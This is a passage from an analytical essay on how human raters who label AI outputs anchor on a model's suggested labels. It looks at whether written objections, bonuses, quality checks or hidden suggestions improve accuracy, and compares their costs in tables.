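Checking takes much longer than reading. In the first round of the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, workers checked 25.2 single-sentence items an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each. In the last round, when most groups also had AI help to read, the average was 13.0 an hour, or 4.6 minutes each. At the faster rate, a response with 20 factual sentences would take 48 minutes to check. Raters with a five-minute limit are instead judging how the answer reads and perhaps looking up one or two claims.

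Experiments on finding errors in long outputs are hard to run because the researchers need to know every fault. Jain and colleagues used single sentences partly because reliable reference answers were easier to collect for them than for whole responses. They also describe OpenAI research on an AI critic that looks for faults in other models' work. The critic did better than individual people, but people working with the critic did not do better than the critic alone. This suggests that people miss a good deal unaided, though it doesn't show how much worse they get as outputs grow longer.

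A rater who objects to part of a long answer may also miss its error, because the error may be in one sentence and the objection about another. In the German car experiment, by contrast, the mechanics argued against a price, so any sound argument was relevant.

Suppose a response makes 40 claims, one of them wrong, and the labeller picks one claim to argue against. A random pick has a 1 in 40 chance of hitting the error. If the wrong claim looks odd enough that the labeller is ten times as likely to pick it as any other single claim, the chance rises to 10/49, or about 20%. With objections to three different claims, it rises to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but even a labeller with quite good instincts would usually miss the error with one objection. Three objections take longer to write, and a labeller whose objections all miss may end up more confident in the answer than before.

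The opposite problem is that a long response nearly always contains something to object to. The car experts' arguments were informative because the experts produced more of them when the price was implausible. If every 800-word answer has an awkward paragraph and a slightly vague claim, labellers will find objections to good and bad answers almost equally easily. When the assistant prefers response A, the exercise also directs attention to A's faults. A labeller who finds one small mistake in A and doesn't look as hard at B could switch to B even though B contains three worse mistakes.

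A narrower question might work better on long material, such as *Which claim in this response would change your choice if it were wrong? Check that one.* The labeller would not catch every error, but would check the part of the answer that matters most for the label. This would probably take two to five minutes, judging by the experience of Jain's workers.

### Paying for accuracy

Experiments suggest that a developer can't remove anchoring just by paying people to think harder. Wilson and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, offered a prize for accurate answers, and people were still anchored. Enke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, tested much larger incentives. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tests of anchoring and three other biases, with no payment for accuracy, an ordinary laboratory payment or a very large one.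 The very large payment made people take about 40% longer, but their performance improved slightly or not at all, depending on the task, and the payment did not come close to removing the bias in any of them.

*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) offers a good explanation of why pay alone may not reduce anchoring. People who want to be accurate will move further from an anchor if they know which way to go. Often they don't know, and some suspect that they have already moved too far. When people were certain of the direction, incentives did move their estimates further from the anchor. A labeller looking at a suggested 8 out of 10 usually doesn't know whether the right score is higher or lower, so money alone gives them no reason to change it.

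Jain and colleagues found something similar with fact-checkers. They offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly rate for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Anyone could earn this bonus, unlike the one in the emissions experiment. Workers evidently cared about it, because they slowed down. Among those without AI help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. Among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance. If anything, the gap between their accuracy and that of unaided workers on the AI's errors was larger when both groups had the bonus.

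So a bonus seems to make people try harder, but they can spend that extra effort on a wrong suggestion. Consider-the-opposite at least directs their effort towards finding reasons the suggestion might be wrong. The two might work better together than either alone, but nobody seems to have tested the combination on raters.

Whether raters are paid by the hour or by the task probably matters more than a bonus. Someone who gets $15 an hour loses nothing by spending another minute on an item, provided the employer doesn't penalise slow work. Someone who gets $1.25 for a five-minute task sees their effective rate fall from $15 an hour to $12.50 if the task takes six minutes, so they have a good reason to write the shortest objection the software will accept. A developer who adds the prompt should therefore raise both the time allowance and the payment per task, so that labellers don't earn less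 per hour because of the extra work.

### What the quality checks reward

Employers check raters' work, but many raters are unsure what standards they have to meet. Only 14% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended at some point, and most of them were not paid while suspended. One worker described having to be 97% accurate using guidelines that did not cover many of the responses.

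A rater in this position has to guess what the checker expects. If everyone sees the same suggested label, that label is a very good guess. A rater who thinks the model is wrong may still choose the suggested label, because other raters and the reviewer have probably seen it too. The rater hasn't been anchored in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, and writing down objections won't change the choice. The rater might even argue well against the suggested label and then accept it.

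Hidden test questions with known answers are a better check than agreement with other people, but they can also reward copying. If an employer scored Jain's first-round workers on a random sample of sentences, someone who copied every AI suggestion would score about 13 points higher than a typical unaided worker. To reward raters for catching errors, the employer would need test questions that contain a much higher share of wrong suggestions than normal work does, and would need to report accuracy on those separately.

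Raters also have to judge things they don't understand. Only 13% of those surveyed said they were never given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Someone who understands the introduction of a medical answer but not the dosage will find it easier to object to the introduction. An "I can't judge this" button that raters could use without penalty would be more useful here than a box for counterarguments.

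### Writing the same reason all week

We don't know how quickly labellers' written reasons become formulaic, but people seem to speed up early. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. Some of the speed-up was surely learning, and the first three tables may have been harder. But if people cut their time per item by about a third within ten items, labellers who think hard about their written reasons on the first day could be giving them very little thought by the end of the week.

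Careless answers are common even when people only have to click. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), each participant judged five models' responses to a work task. The researchers discarded and re-collected about 43% of the original data, for reasons including failed attention checks, nearly identical ratings, very little time on the page and contradictory answers. Careful recruitment seems to help a lot. Xu and colleagues used fact-checkers who had already qualified for AI work, and excluded only 4 of 424 for failing attention checks. A developer with a stable, experienced workforce is closer to Xu and colleagues' situation, though their fact-checkers worked for less than an hour on average.

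Raters can also get a chatbot to write the objection. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that about 30% of online workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The estimate is three years old, and chatbots are now better and far more widely used.

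More recent evidence is a little more reassuring. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 161 people rated advice from humans and AI and wrote down one specific change to it, a task similar to writing an objection. The researchers disabled copy and paste, told people not to use outside tools, and excluded anyone who spent under 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. A program for detecting AI-written text flagged very few of the comments, but the researchers warn that such programs are unreliable. One sentence is also little text for a program to analyse, and participants could easily have asked a chatbot on a phone and retyped the answer.

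If a rater gets the objection from a chatbot, they are reading an opposing case instead of thinking of one, and the developer never chose to supply it. The rater may copy the objection without thinking about it, and a chatbot that runs on the same model as the assistant may share the assistant's mistake. The record would still look excellent, because every item would have a fluent and relevant reason.

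Prompting labellers less often, say on one item in ten, would give them less reason to develop a stock phrase or use a chatbot. Asking them to highlight the doubtful sentence instead of describing it would remove most of the writing. Highlighting is also harder to hand to a chatbot in a hurry and easier to check, since the developer can see whether the marked sentence is wrong. But a highlight doesn't show that the labeller has any reason for the doubt.

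### The price of one more minute

The technique's cost depends mainly on how long an item already takes. The table is based on the assumptions that writing an objection adds one minute and that raters earn the same hourly rate for it.

| Work | Items per hour | Time per item | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sentences, first round (Jain and colleagues) | 25.2 | 143 seconds | 42% |
| Mixed oversight questions (Xu and colleagues) | 20.2 | 178 seconds | 34% |
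| Checking sentences, second round (Jain and colleagues) | 14.2 | 254 seconds | 24% |
| A two-hour expert task (invented) | 0.5 | 7,200 seconds | 0.8% |

The extra minute costs 25 cents at $15 an hour and $6.67 at the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for attorneys. But it adds the smallest percentage to the bill when experts do long tasks, and experts are also the most likely to think of a good objection. The case for the technique is weakest for quick, poorly paid work, where the minute adds the largest percentage and raters have the least expertise to draw on.

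A developer could spend the same money on more raters. In the first round of Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right on 75.1% of sentences, and a majority vote with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). Those raters saw no suggestion, and voting helps less when everyone sees the same suggestion.

We can compare the options using the earlier invented example, in which the model is right on 80% of items. Each rater accepts its suggestion without checking 40% of the time and otherwise judges with 70% accuracy. Suppose that a one-minute objection reduces unchecked acceptance to 25%, which is about the size of the fall in anchoring that Nagtegaal and colleagues found. At 143 seconds an item, adding the minute for five raters costs about as much as hiring two more.

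| Option | Cost | Majority right when the model is right | Majority right when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters see the suggestion | 100 | 96% | 35% | 84% |
| Five raters see it and write objections | 142 | 92% | 55% | 85% |
| Seven raters see it | 140 | 98% | 33% | 85% |
| Five raters, suggestion hidden | 100 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Seven raters, suggestion hidden | 140 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

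Having raters write objections gives the same overall accuracy as hiring two more raters, but it corrects many more of the model's errors. Hiding the model's suggestion corrects even more and costs nothing. Hiding it would compare less well if the model were better. If the model were right on 95% of items, seven raters who saw its suggestions would be right on about 94%, compared with 87% for seven who didn't. With a model that accurate, though, the developer could skip the raters and use the model's labels. The example also makes a generous assumption about how difficult the model's errors are, which favours hiding the suggestion most.

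The developer could show raters the model's suggestion after they give a first answer, and ask for written reasons only when the two disagree. Raters could not avoid the writing by agreeing with the model, because they would answer before seeing its suggestion. If workers and AI were as accurate as in Jain's first round and made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 31% of sentences, so a minute of writing on each of those would add about 13% to the cost. However, raters would never have to question an answer if they and the model had made the same mistake.

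Using the prompt only where the model has low confidence adds even less time. Jain's AI had low confidence on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. A minute on every sentence would add 32 hours to about 76 hours of rating, but a minute on only those 280 would add less than 5 hours, or 6%. Scepticism also does the least harm on these sentences, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them. To break even there, the technique would have to gain 1.5 points on wrong answers for every point it lost on correct ones, compared with 12 points on the other sentences, where the AI was right about 92% of the time.

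Slightly more than half of the AI's mistakes, about 125 out of 236, were on sentences where it was more confident. A prompt that appears only when the AI is unsure would miss all of these, and raters might well take its absence as a sign that they can relax. Adding the prompt to a random 5% of the confident items would take little more than an hour and would make its absence less informative.
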